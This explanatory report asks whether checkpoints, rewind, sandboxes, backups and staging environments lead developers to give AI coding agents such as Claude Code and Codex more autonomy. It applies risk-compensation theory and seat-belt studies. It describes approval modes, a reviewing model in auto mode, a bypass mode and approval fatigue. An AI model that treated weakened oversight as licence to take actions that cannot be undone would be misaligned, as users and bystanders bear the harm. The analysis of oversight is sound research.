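# Do checkpoints, undo and sandboxes lead people to give AI agents more autonomy? The evidence on risk compensation

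## What these features do, and what risk compensation would mean for them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on a computer as well as answer questions. A coding agent, for example, reads a software project's files, edits them, runs commands and checks the results, often taking dozens of steps between user instructions. Some of those steps go wrong, so the companies that sell agents have added features that reduce the damage from mistakes, either by saving copies that can be restored or by limiting what the agent can affect.

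Researchers in road safety and injury prevention have argued for decades about whether people take more risks when they are protected, an effect they call risk compensation. The same idea could apply to AI agents, because a developer who can undo an agent's work with two key presses has less reason to watch it. Whether that leaves the developer worse off depends a good deal on what each feature covers.

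### Four kinds of protection, on one task

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to delete unused files from an old project, give confusing functions better names, update the outside libraries the project relies on, and make sure everything still runs.

A checkpoint is a saved state of the files or the conversation to which the user can return. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, every user prompt creates one automatically. The software copies each file before the agent's editing tools change it. A rewind then deletes the files the agent created and restores the old contents of those it modified, according to Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on the same system. If the new function names are bad, the developer can open a menu, pick the prompt that came before the renaming, and restore the code, the conversation or both. A rewind only repairs damage after it has happened,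 and it covers only changes made with the editing tools. If the agent removed the unused files with a shell command (an instruction given directly to the operating system), a rewind will not bring them back.

Version control does a similar job over months and years. Git, the usual program for it, stores snapshots called commits, and a developer can compare any two of them or return to an earlier one. In *Agent approvals & security*, OpenAI advises users of its coding agent, Codex, to start from a clean state on a separate branch (a parallel line of changes) and to commit often, so that they can roll back in small steps. Git can only return to what somebody committed. A backup is a copy of data on other storage, usually made on a schedule. It matters most for things that Git does not normally hold, such as a project's database. Restoring a backup loses whatever changed since it was made. Rollback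 is the general word for returning a system to an earlier saved state by any of these means.

A sandbox acts earlier, when the agent tries to do something. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for governments, describes sandboxing as limiting how agents can directly influence the world. The operating system, or a container (a closed-off environment for running programs), blocks certain actions. By default, Codex on a user's own machine can write only inside the project folder and temporary directories, and it has no network access. So on the tidying job, Codex can do the renaming without asking, but it has to ask the developer for permission to do the library update because the new versions must be downloaded.

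Sandbox defaults differ between products. In Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, turning on the sandbox does not by itself block outgoing network traffic, according to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*. A sandbox also doesn't keep copies of files. An agent can wreck every file in the project folder without exceeding the sandbox's limits, and the developer then needs a checkpoint or a commit to get the files back.

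A staging environment is a copy of a live system on which a team tries changes first. Say the project runs a shop's website. The developer puts the tidied version on the copy, tests a purchase, and finds, before any customer does, that one of the "unused" files was producing the invoices. This protection depends on how well the copy is separated from the live site. If the two share a database, a mistaken deletion on the copy also deletes the live site's data.

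### How a user hands over control

Autonomy here means how much an agent may do without a person approving or watching each step. None of the four features sets the level of autonomy. Microsoft distinguishes approval, which determines whether an action can run without confirmation, from sandboxing, which determines which resources a process can reach once it runs. A user can set the two separately. Codex, for instance, has a setting that turns off every approval prompt but leaves the sandbox in place.

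At the cautious end, the user approves each step. According to Anthropic, the agent in Claude Code's Manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. A user who tires of this can allow whole classes of action. The "accept edits" mode allows file edits and a few routine file commands inside the project folder, and the user can add rules, such as always permitting the test suite.

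Auto-approve settings go further and let an agent act without asking the user, but they differ widely in what they allow. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the riskier actions in the user's place. By default, it blocks deployments to live systems, mass deletion of cloud storage and many other actions. Claude Code also has a bypass mode in which almost nothing stops the agent.

Finally, the user can start the agent and walk away. An unattended agent can still have narrow permissions. When a script runs Claude Code without setting a permission mode, current versions start in Manual mode and refuse any action that needs the user's approval, unless the user arranged that approval beforehand.

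There are two reasons not to read every move along this scale as a sign that users feel safer.

Vendors themselves tie autonomy to recoverability. When Codex starts, it checks whether the folder is under version control and recommends letting the agent edit files and run commands if it is, or read-only access if it isn't. Anthropic introduced checkpoints as a way to take on "more ambitious and wide-scale tasks", and auto mode has since become the default mode for interactive sessions in Claude Code. Autonomy can therefore rise because a company changed a default. The company's decision may be sensible, and may even be risk compensation on its part, but it is little evidence of how users respond to protection.

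The other reason is approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many permission prompts. Microsoft lists it among the limits of relying on approvals, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes reducing it as a main purpose of the feature. Someone who switches the prompts off after answering forty of them may be bored rather than reassured, and a usage log doesn't show which.

### Risk compensation and its relatives

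Risk compensation means taking more risk in response to feeling better protected. James Hedlund, in a lecture to a world conference on injury prevention, described it as people "using up" the additional safety through riskier actions. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) opens with an example in which engineers show that airbags cut the risk of injury by 25 percent for any given number and severity of crashes. Injuries will fall by 25 percent only if drivers go on driving as they did before. If they speed up, the reduction will be smaller.

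The missing part of the gain is the offset, which is simple to write down. Let H₀ be the harm before the device, H₁ the harm with the device if nobody changed their behaviour, and H₂ the harm that actually follows. Then

offset = (H₂ − H₁) / (H₀ − H₁).

An offset of 0 means that changes in people's behavior cancelled none of the device's benefit. An offset of 1 means they cancelled all of it, and above 1 people are worse off than they were without the device.

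The Peltzman effect is risk compensation that offsets some or all of the benefit of a safety rule or device. It is named after the economist Sam Peltzman, whose 1975 study of American car safety rules found no fall in road deaths. Perhaps because of that result, people often misuse the term to mean that safety measures achieve nothing. David Henderson, an economist who attended an early workshop on the study, explains in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* that the effect implies some offsetting behaviour, but not any particular amount of it. Peltzman takes much the same view in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, where he says that his critics accept the basic theory and that the continuing debate is about the size of the effect in particular cases.

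The psychologist Gerald Wilde developed a much stronger theory, risk homeostasis. In his account, people constantly compare the risk they feel with the risk they are willing to accept, and act to close the gap. When a safety device makes them feel safer, they take more risk until they are back at the level they accept. This would cancel virtually all of the device's benefit, and Vrolix explains that under this theory, lasting gains come only from changing how much risk people will accept. The theory predicts that developers with checkpoints will keep giving agents more autonomy until they face as much risk as before. Critics object that Wilde never explained in detail how people set their accepted level of risk or how anyone could measure it, which makes the theory hard to test.

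Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk because someone or something else bears part of the loss. The term comes from insurance, where drivers with a policy have less reason to avoid a crash and the insurer cannot see how carefully they drive. A developer who lets an agent work freely on her own files, knowing she can restore them, may be compensating for risk, but she still bears any loss herself. A contractor who does the same on a client's server has shifted part of any loss to the client.

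Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, apply both ideas to agents. They propose that every permission an agent receives come with its own recovery action, so that a broken task does not leave the user stranded. But they also hypothesize that if recovery becomes easy and reliable, developers may put less work into checking at the start whether an action is what the user wanted. Users could then bear the losses that recovery doesn't undo, even if they took no extra risk themselves.

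### Three claims that share a name

Risk compensation with AI agents could mean that people give agents more autonomy, that they take less care with each task, or that total harm rises. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Users can give an agent more autonomy without becoming less careful. Anthropic recommends the accept-edits mode to users who prefer to read all the changes together afterwards rather than approve them one at a time. A developer who does this gives the agent more freedom but may well inspect its work more closely, since a complete set of changes is easier to judge than a series of fragments. Users can also become less careful without giving the agent more autonomy, for example by clicking "yes" to every prompt without reading it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related problem, automation bias, in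 which people who oversee AI systems trust them too much.

An invented example shows how risk compensation could affect harm. A developer gives an agent 20 tidying jobs a month and approves every step. One job in ten goes wrong, and each failure takes five hours to repair, so she loses ten hours a month. Then her tool gains checkpoints, which cut each repair to one hour. If she kept working the same way, she would lose two hours a month. Instead, she turns on auto-approve, stops reading most of the output, and hands over 40 jobs a month, of which 15 percent go wrong. She now has six failures a month and loses six hours.

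In this example, autonomy has risen, care has fallen and failures have tripled, but her total loss has still dropped from ten hours to six. The offset is (6 − 2) / (10 − 2), or one half. She has also benefited from having twice as many jobs done. Henderson made the same point about cars in that workshop, noting that driving faster saves time, which a count of deaths and injuries leaves out. For homeostasis to hold, she would have to keep relaxing her oversight until she had ten failures a month.

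In practice, people can take more risk in response to protection and still be safer overall. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023) had masked and unmasked testers ask pedestrians in Paris for directions, across more than 4,500 encounters. Pedestrians stood between one and four centimetres closer to masked testers. The team then put the results into a model of contagion with assumptions deliberately unfavourable to masks, namely that a mask would only halve the risk and that people would come 15 centimetres closer. Even so, the lost distance never cancelled the mask's protection. The study doesn't show whether the same is true of software.

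### What falls outside the protection

The example of the 40 jobs conveniently assumes that a checkpoint can repair every failure. But each checkpoint, backup or sandbox has a protected scope, the set of effects it can reverse or contain. Harm that the feature in use can neither reverse nor contain is an out-of-scope mishap.

An agent tidying a project might rewrite a script that emails notices to customers, then run it to check that it still works. Rewinding to a checkpoint would restore the old script, but it could not recall the emails. Microsoft warns that restoring files does not reverse completed commands, network requests, deployments or changes to outside services.

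One feature can cover a mishap that another doesn't. A sandbox with the network switched off would have stopped the emails but wouldn't have helped with the script. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. Bhatia and Neuman describe an assistant that pays a holding deposit on a flat, after which the letting agency's agent demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor correctly halts the process, which protects the user's data, but the deposit is already lost.

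The gaps are also not always where a user would expect them. Claude Code's auto mode can protect existing files better than its accept-edits mode, the opposite of what a user would infer from the names. In accept-edits mode, the agent can delete files in the project folder with a shell command without asking, and a rewind does not restore files deleted this way. Auto mode gives the agent more freedom in most respects, but by default it blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session.

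Vrolix describes an older model by Klebelsberg that separates objective safety, the protection people have, from subjective safety, the protection they feel. In this model, safety improves when objective safety grows faster than subjective safety, and worsens when the reverse happens. A developer who mistakes a checkpoint for a general undo button could plausibly become less safe in this way.

Even a developer who judges checkpoints accurately can end up worse off. If the earlier numbers stay the same, except that one failure in twenty is like the emails and loses her 100 hours with or without checkpoints, her average loss before checkpoints is 19.5 hours a month. Checkpoints reduce it to 11.9 hours if she keeps her old habits, but with auto-approve and 40 jobs it rises to 35.7, nearly double the original loss. When checkpoints could repair everything, failures could rise from two a month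 to ten before she was worse off, but now they can rise only to just over three.

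## Theory: when a safety net should lead to more risk

The example of the 40 jobs assumed that the developer would double her delegation once she had checkpoints. Economic theory offers a reason she might, and some idea of when she would stop. The reasoning goes back to Peltzman's study of car safety, which, as Vrolix explains, treated driving as a choice between two things people want, safety and "driving intensity" (speed, thrills and recklessness). More intensity brings a higher chance of dying. A safety device reduces that added risk, so drivers are likely to choose more intensity, just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls.

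Suppose a developer has a long list of tasks she could hand to an agent. The main benefit of leaving the agent unattended on a task is the time she saves by not watching it. The downside is the expected loss, which is the chance of a mishap multiplied by how much she would lose from it. She starts with the tasks that save her the most time and stops when the benefit of one more unattended task equals its expected loss. If a checkpoint reduces the damage from mistakes, the expected loss falls on every task, so she leaves the agent unattended on more of them.

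The argument predicts the direction of the change but not its size, which depends on how many tasks the user had only just decided against delegating. If there were dozens, she will delegate a lot more. If there were none, her behaviour won't change.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a book on the law and economics of data, puts a similar trade-off into a formula. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lets a be the share of an agent's actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action. A further term, β, captures how errors spread when later actions build on earlier unreviewed ones. The average cost per action is then

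T(a) = c(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa),

which is lowest at a = (c − h) / (2βh), provided that this falls between 0 and 1. Take β as 1.5. If the harm from an unreviewed action is 80 percent of the cost of a review, the cheapest policy leaves 8 percent of actions unreviewed. If the harm drops to 30 percent of the cost of a review, the cheapest policy leaves 78 percent unreviewed.

With those shares in the formula, total cost falls from 0.99 to 0.73 times the cost of a review, but the harm included in that total rises almost sevenfold, from 0.075 to 0.51. In this model, harm keeps growing as each mistake does less damage, until the agent works with no review. After that, there is no more review to give up, so any further improvement reduces harm. The formula assumes that a reviewed action never does damage, which overstates how well reviewers catch mistakes, and according to the book, nobody has estimated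 its parameters for a real agent. The formula shows that a sensible person who is only trying to keep costs down could cancel a safety gain several times over, but it isn't evidence that anyone does.

Users may also respond in jumps rather than gradually. In *Delegation and Oversight*, Caro-Burnett (2026) models a user who compares the expected gain from delegating with the value of doing the work herself. If delegating is the better option, she delegates as much as the product permits; otherwise she delegates nothing. Making mistakes less harmful would then have no effect on most users, but would greatly increase delegation among those who had been close to delegating. Once a user delegates, the vendor's limit determines how much autonomy she gives the agent.

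In this model, vendors have a reason to sell better oversight tools together with higher limits on autonomy, because the customers who delegate most also gain most from tools that help the agent carry out their wishes. Caro-Burnett scored 35 AI products and deployments with ChatGPT's help and found a correlation of 0.55 between the richness of the interface and the autonomy offered. The correlation was 0.90 among the 14 general-purpose commercial ones. The examples were hand-picked, so these figures are only illustrative, but they give another reason for caution when autonomy rises after a product gains a safety feature, since the vendor may have planned both at once.

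### A worked example

Some invented numbers make it easier to see what cheaper mistakes do to total loss. Say that 2 percent of unattended tasks end in a mishap that a checkpoint can repair, and that each of these costs 100. Another 0.1 percent end in an out-of-scope mishap, such as an email to customers with the wrong prices, which costs 2,000. For simplicity, tasks that the developer supervises always go right. The expected loss per unattended task is

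0.02 × 100 + 0.001 × 2,000 = 2 + 2 = 4.

A checkpoint cuts the cost of the first kind of mishap from 100 to 5 and does nothing about the second. The expected loss becomes

0.02 × 5 + 0.001 × 2,000 = 0.1 + 2 = 2.1.

Without checkpoints, a developer who gives an agent 100 unattended tasks a month loses 400 on average. Checkpoints reduce that loss to 210 if her habits don't change. If she increases her unattended tasks to 190 a month, 1.9 times as many, her total loss returns to about 400.

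Repairable mishaps used to cost her 200 a month, and at 190 tasks they cost 19. She would have to delegate 20 times as much as before the checkpoint for that loss to return to 200. Out-of-scope mishaps also used to cost her 200 a month, but at 190 tasks they cost 380. The checkpoint doesn't reduce that loss, so any extra delegation raises it above 200.

In general, let p be the rate of in-scope mishaps, with a cost of c before the feature arrives and c′ afterwards, and let q be the rate of out-of-scope mishaps, with a cost of D throughout. Total loss returns to its old level when the number of unattended tasks has grown by a factor of

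k = (pc + qD) / (pc′ + qD).

The formula simplifies to k = 1 / (1 − sr), where s is the share of the original loss that falls within the protected scope and r is the fraction of that share the feature removes. In the example, s is 0.5 and r is 0.95, so k is about 1.9. A perfect checkpoint, with r equal to 1, would raise k only to 2. With r still at 0.95, k would be 6.9 if s were 0.9, and 1.1 if s were 0.1. So improving the checkpoint matters much less than knowing how much of the loss it covers.

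That share is hard to judge from experience. In the example, 20 of every 21 mishaps are repairable, so a developer who counts mishaps will find that the undo button nearly always works. But those 20 account for only half of her original loss. At 100 tasks a month, she has a mishap that can't be undone about once in ten months.

The example so far changes only how much autonomy she gives the agent and assumes she takes the same care over each task. If she also writes vaguer instructions or skims the output, the mishap rates will rise too. If both rates rise by the same factor, total loss returns to its old level when that factor times the growth in tasks reaches 1.9. With 50 percent more tasks and mishaps 30 percent more frequent, the product is 1.5 × 1.3 = 1.95. She would then be slightly worse off than before she had checkpoints, although neither change alone would have been enough to make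 her so.

### Wilde's thermostat

Economic theory allows the number of tasks to grow by any factor. Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis predicts a factor of exactly 1.9, because that returns the risk to its previous level. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, Wilde (1982) argues that the accident rate in a population ultimately depends only on the level of risk that people accept, which he calls the target level of risk.

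Wilde's fuller statement of the theory, in the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011), has an example much like the one above. If a new cigarette caused half as many deaths per cigarette, smokers who cared about their health exactly as much as before would smoke twice as many, and each smoker's risk would stay the same. Wilde compares the process to a thermostat. A bad thermometer or a slow furnace makes the temperature of a house fluctuate, but the average over time stays at the thermostat's setting. That setting corresponds to people's target level of risk. Because people learn about accidents late, the accident rate can drift for a while after a new safety measure. Wilde's favoured way of lowering the target is to reward people for accident-free work.

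Wilde's claim is about accidents per hour of exposure or per head of population, and he accepts that accidents per kilometre driven have fallen a great deal. So a finding that agents now cause smaller losses per task would not contradict his claim. A fair test would measure each developer's total loss over a month or a year.

Even with the right measure, the theory is hard to disprove. *Risk Compensation* (Masliah, 2018) summarises an objection by the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik that the theory predicts accidents will stay level after a safety measure, but can also explain a fall by assuming that the target level of risk changed. Wilde's cigarette example adds a second difficulty, because he expects people who smoke more to give up other unhealthy habits, which keeps the overall death rate the same. By that logic, if a developer's losses from agents changed, the developer could always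 be making up the difference somewhere that nobody measured.

It is also hard to see how the feedback would work. A thermostat measures the temperature of the room it controls, but few drivers know their country's accident rate, and most have too few crashes of their own to learn from. Vrolix reports a related criticism, that Wilde stated his principle for whole populations and it doesn't transfer easily to individuals. The developer in the example gets plenty of feedback about repairable mishaps, which happen twice a month, but almost none about serious ones.

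A third difficulty lies in Wilde's own definition. He says that people arrive at their target level of risk by weighing the benefits and drawbacks of safe and risky behaviour. A checkpoint changes those drawbacks, so it is not obvious why people should arrive at the same level of risk afterwards, and Peltzman's version of the argument does not require them to.

A better approach is to measure the size of the response. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, writes the actual change in safety as (1 + f) times the change engineers would expect if nobody altered their behaviour. The offset defined earlier is −f. Under homeostasis, f is always −1, but Evans places real road measures in every part of the range. He also allows for values above 0, where people become more careful. For example, fastening a seat belt may remind a driver that crashes happen. A prompt to save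 a commit before an agent starts work could have the same effect on a developer.

Risk homeostasis may be most accurate when a group actually sets a target level of risk, as software teams do when they adopt an error budget, the amount of failure they will accept over a given period. For an individual developer with a new undo button, the economic version seems the better starting point.

### When more loss is a good bargain

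Counting only losses leaves out what the developer gains by leaving the agent alone. Before she had checkpoints, she did this only for tasks where it was worth at least 4 to her. Now she does it whenever it is worth more than 2.1. Suppose she has 150 tasks a month where it is worth 3 each. She used to supervise these tasks but no longer does.

With 250 unattended tasks, she loses an average of 525 a month, compared with 400 before. The offset under the earlier formula is about 1.7, so her response more than cancels the reduction in losses from the checkpoint. However, the 150 extra tasks bring her 450 in saved time, which leaves her 325 a month better off than without checkpoints after subtracting the additional loss of 125. If she had stayed at 100 tasks, she would have gained only 190.

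*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) takes a similar view of organisations that use coding agents. It treats autonomy as a budget, in which the value of usable work has to justify the computing cost, the expected loss from failures and the human attention the agent takes up. On this view, a company can also supervise too much, for example by paying an expensive engineer to do repetitive, easily checked work that an agent could do safely.

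More generally, if a developer bears all of the losses herself and estimates them correctly, making mistakes less harmful cannot leave her worse off on average, because she can always carry on as before. If she takes more risk, she does so because she prefers the result. So if mishaps increase after a company introduces checkpoints, we can't conclude from this that the checkpoints were a bad idea. But this argument depends on both conditions, and with agents there are good reasons to doubt each of them.

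### When someone else pays, or the user is wrong about the protection

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that an agent's action may affect coworkers, clients and passengers who never saw the request behind it. Suppose that customers bear 1,500 of the 2,000 that each out-of-scope mishap costs, and that checkpoints cut the developer's own expected loss per task from 2.5 to 0.6. She will then stop supervising a task even if doing so is worth only 1 to her. Each such task leaves her 0.4 better off and her customers 1.5 worse off.

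Before the checkpoint, she would have supervised this task. The checkpoint did not itself raise the customers' risk, but it removed most of the developer's private reason for care, and her care had also protected them. Her own expected loss fell by 76 percent, while the combined loss to everyone fell by less than half. Peltzman had the same worry about pedestrians, who share the road with drivers but are not protected by the drivers' safety equipment. If the developer had to compensate her customers in full, she would go back to supervising every task worth less than 2.1.

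Misjudging what a safety net covers can do as much damage, even when nobody else is involved. A developer who thinks a checkpoint can undo anything expects to lose only 5 from a mishap of either kind, so she puts her expected loss at 0.105 per task. The true figure is 20 times that, or 2.1. She will therefore leave the agent alone with a task worth 0.5 to her, and lose 1.6 on average each time.

Experience corrects this belief slowly. An out-of-scope mishap happens once in 1,000 tasks, so she has about a 60 percent chance of getting through 500 tasks without seeing one. During those tasks, the undo button will have worked whenever she pressed it. Wilde also accepts that, in his thermostat model, actual risk can stay off target permanently if people consistently overestimate or underestimate it.

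The economist Kip Viscusi called this sort of complacency a "lulling effect" in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985), a study prompted by child-resistant caps on medicine bottles. In his account, people misjudge how much a safety measure protects them and take fewer precautions. He thought they could also become less careful with products that the measure doesn't cover. Similarly, a developer who gets used to rewinding an agent's file edits might pay less attention when the agent is working on a live database.

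People can feel safer without overestimating their protection, though. In *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions*, Viscusi and Cavallo (1994) gave 200 people child-resistant cigarette lighters. The users thought the lighters were safer but showed no clear sign of exaggerating the improvement. A lighter has one obvious danger, and the protection against it is easy to understand, but it is much harder to know what an undo command covers. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) argues that having an undo command is not enough to justify autonomy, because recovery also depends on factors such as whether the system saved the right earlier state and whether restoring it would destroy later work.

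### Which features people are likely to respond to

All of this assumes that people notice the protection and are free to act on it. In his lecture on injury prevention, Hedlund proposed four conditions for judging whether a safety measure will change behaviour, and Vrolix describes them in detail. People must be able to see the measure, it must affect them physically or change how they feel about the risk, they must have a motive to behave differently, and they must have enough control over their behaviour to change it. Hedlund's rule of thumb is that people probably won't compensate if any of these conditions is missing.

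Checkpoints meet all four conditions. The rewind menu is in plain view, and a developer who uses it gets direct feedback because her files are back within seconds. Checkpoints make a mistake feel like a minor nuisance instead of a lost afternoon. She has a motive to stop watching the agent, because it saves her time and tedium. She also has control, since she can usually turn on auto-approve herself unless her employer has locked the setting.

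The prediction is less clear for sandboxes. A user may hardly notice a sandbox until it blocks something, although she will notice that the agent asks for permission less often. She has the same motive to supervise less as she does with checkpoints, but a locked sandbox with no network access prevents the agent from sending emails or changing a live site, however little she supervises. She can still stop reading the code the agent writes inside the project folder, so any compensation would show up as less care over work that the sandbox permits. If she can widen the sandbox whenever it gets in her way, the restriction is much weaker.

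If a hosting company backs up every customer's database each night but never mentions it, the backup fails the first condition, and a developer who doesn't know about it has no reason to work differently. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* makes the same distinction with cars, where better brakes encourage people to drive faster but a shatterproof windscreen does not. On this theory, a silent backup should deliver its full benefit, with an offset of zero.

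The backup probably won't stay secret, however. A customer learns about it the first time the company restores her data. The company's own engineers knew all along, and they may decide how much an agent can do by default. Hedlund's conditions then apply to them. Secrecy can also harm a customer, who may spend days rebuilding her data by hand because she doesn't know a copy exists.

Elvik, whose list of factors also appears in Vrolix, expects people to compensate more for measures that make accidents less likely than for measures that make them less severe. A sandbox prevents some mishaps altogether, while a checkpoint, like an airbag, limits the harm, so people would compensate more for sandboxes. But the usual explanation for the pattern is feedback, because drivers feel better brakes every time they slow down and don't feel an airbag until they crash. Developers may rewind an agent's work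 several times a week, so in this respect a checkpoint is more like the brakes.

According to Elvik's list, people also relax more if they were already being careful because of the danger in question. A developer who used to read every command for fear of losing her files therefore has more caution to give up than one who never read them. Another factor on the list is the size of the likely material damage. People adapt more when it is small, which fits everyday, repairable mishaps better than rare, expensive ones. Unfortunately, the same supervision guards against both, so people who relax it because of the small mishaps also become less protected against the expensive ones.

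### The people who build agents may relax too

Bhatia and Neuman hypothesize that easy recovery weakens intent checks. Their hypothesis is about the companies and engineers who build agents, rather than the users discussed so far. An agent has to estimate whether an action is what the user meant, and its builder has to choose how confident it must be before it acts. If the builder requires too much confidence, the agent keeps stopping to ask, which leads to approval fatigue, and if the builder requires too little, the agent does things that nobody wanted.

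When mistakes are easy to undo, builders have more reason to let an agent act on less certainty. Suppose a system automatically releases money held for a failed booking and tries again in the background. The agent can then guess wrong more often without the user noticing much, and the builder gets a product that feels faster and asks fewer questions. But the builder may not be the one who has to deal with the repeated rollbacks or bear the risks that come with them. Bhatia and Neuman see these as the classic conditions for moral hazard.

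Suppose, in the earlier example, that a lower bar tripled the rate of both kinds of mishap. With a checkpoint, the expected loss per task would be 0.3 from repairable mishaps and 6 from the others. The total of 6.3 is well above the 4 that the user faced before she had any protection, even though she would not have changed her behaviour. If the builder lowered the bar only for actions that the system can actually reverse, the total would be 2.3. Bhatia and Neuman want the required confidence to depend mainly on reversibility, so their proposal relies heavily on the agent's ability to tell reversible actions from irreversible ones.

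To restore the incentive for care, Bhatia and Neuman propose that a rollback should leave a lasting mark against the agent on its reputation record, even if the system undid the action completely. Other systems would then trust the agent less in future. The record would be separate from the confidence score for any single action. They compare this to aviation safety programmes, which record near misses in which nobody was hurt. Some older security systems already lowered their trust in outsiders who presented bad credentials. Bhatia and Neuman would extend the idea to agents that are cooperating in good faith, and to whoever issued their permissions.

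In the model's terms, the mark restores a penalty for repairable mistakes and places it on the side that can prevent them. It has some weaknesses. A builder could protect an agent's reputation by making rollbacks harder to trigger, which would hurt users. People also undo things because they have changed their minds, even when the agent did nothing wrong, and Bhatia and Neuman argue that nobody can be certain what a user intended. And because the penalty is triggered by a recovery, a mistake that can't be undone, such as an email that no system can recall, would have to be recorded another way.

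They note that researchers still dispute risk compensation even in the safety fields it came from, and say they have not measured the weakening of intent checks in any working agent system.

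## Population studies of safety rules and devices

Most of the evidence comes from road safety, because governments count almost every road death and have changed the rules for cars many times. These records reflect what people do when real injuries and money are at stake. But they mainly give totals, so researchers have to infer the behaviour behind them. *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited* (1993) notes that nearly all earlier studies could test for riskier driving only indirectly. Some compared the number of lives a device saved with the number engineers had forecast, and attributed the shortfall to riskier driving. Others checked whether deaths had risen among people outside the car, whom the device does not protect.

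Deaths outside the car are a more useful guide for AI agents than deaths of occupants. A seat belt doesn't protect a pedestrian the driver hits, so these deaths are the closest road equivalent to harm from an agent that its checkpoints, undo or sandbox don't cover.

### Peltzman and the car rules of the 1960s

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made carmakers fit a set of safety features. Econlib lists seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, windscreens that resist penetration, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. To estimate how many people would have died without them, Peltzman fitted a statistical model to national death rates from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption, driving speed and the share of young drivers, and projected it into the years after the rules. If the rules worked, actual deaths should have been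 lower than the projection, but they weren't.

Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the devices, for example 120 instead of 100. Peltzman found, in effect, that all 20 of the deaths the devices should have prevented still occurred, which gives an offset of 20/20, or 1. However, in his abstract, reprinted in LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, he attributes this both to drivers' response to the devices and to the safety that people would have bought without any law. Only the drivers' response is risk compensation, so even on his account the offset from behaviour could be below 1.

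In the national data, the rules also appeared to have saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. We would expect this if drivers felt safer and drove faster. But Peltzman found this pattern only when he followed the whole country over time, not when he compared states.

Critics challenged Peltzman's model. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt his equations and found them too unstable to make the prediction on which his whole argument rested. It also found that some of his variables were arbitrary, others overlapped, and his conclusions about young drivers conflicted with their accident records. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had combined deaths with different causes. For instance, more motorcycles on the road will mean more motorcyclist deaths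 even if car drivers don't change their behavior. Once Robertson accounted for cars and motorcycles properly and removed some misleading proxy measures, the rules appeared to have reduced deaths, and pedestrian deaths hadn't changed. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model on richer data and found little or no offset.

The devices themselves are another reason to doubt that riskier driving fully offset their benefits. Drivers don't feel the effect of a padded dashboard or a collapsing steering column until they crash, so by Hedlund's conditions they had little to respond to.

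Peltzman has become less sure of his study. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes him as saying in 1975 that the lack of any effect on the death rate was the result he could put forward "most confidently". Decades later he told Chicago Booth Review that the study was "a primitive piece of work" and that he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. The re-analyses make a full offset unlikely but can't rule out a small one, since they mostly rely on the same kind of aggregate data.

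### Seat-belt laws

Seat-belt laws make a better test because American states passed them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used data on belt use and deaths in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Secondary laws, under which police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else, raised belt use by about 11 percentage points. Primary laws, which let police stop a car solely because a driver was unbelted, raised it by about 22 points.

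Cohen and Einav first compared states with one another and found that those with more seat belt use had more deaths, both inside and outside cars. People are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous, so this pattern can look like risk compensation even when there is none. When Cohen and Einav compared each state only with itself over time, higher belt use went with fewer deaths in both groups. They then looked only at changes in belt use caused by seat belt laws, because the date of a law depended mostly on politics. A 1 percent rise in belt use reduced deaths inside cars by about 0.13 percent and had no clear effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

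There was no clear effect on deaths outside cars, but the margin of error allows for a rise of almost 0.2 percent for each 1 percent rise in belt use, which is larger than the 0.13 percent fall in deaths inside cars. About 35,000 people a year died inside cars and 5,000 outside, so a 1 percent rise in belt use would save about 47 people in cars and, near the top of the margin, kill about 10 others. Belts could have shifted some harm onto bystanders, but probably caused no more than about a fifth as many deaths as they prevented.

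Cohen and Einav had one result that doesn't fit. When they related deaths directly to the laws, leaving out belt use, deaths among people outside cars were 8 or 9 percent higher under primary laws. The increase disappeared in a different version of the model, and they doubted it was risk compensation, but they had no other explanation.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the study with 22 more years of data, during which 21 more states moved to primary laws. Primary laws reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 percent. The original study's odd increase in deaths outside cars was no longer statistically significant. Most of their estimates show no such effect, but when they gave larger states more weight, moving from a secondary to a primary law was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions of the analysis.

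They also found that deaths inside cars were about 5 percent lower in the year a primary law took effect and almost 9 percent lower after four years or more. Under Wilde's theory, the benefit should have faded as drivers returned to their target level of risk.

Crash tests suggest that a seat belt cuts the wearer's risk of death by about 45 percent. If belt use rose from 30 percent before a primary law to 52 percent afterwards, and nobody drove differently, engineers would expect deaths to fall by about 11 percent. A fall of 5 to 9 percent would mean that between about a fifth and a little over half of the expected reduction was offset.

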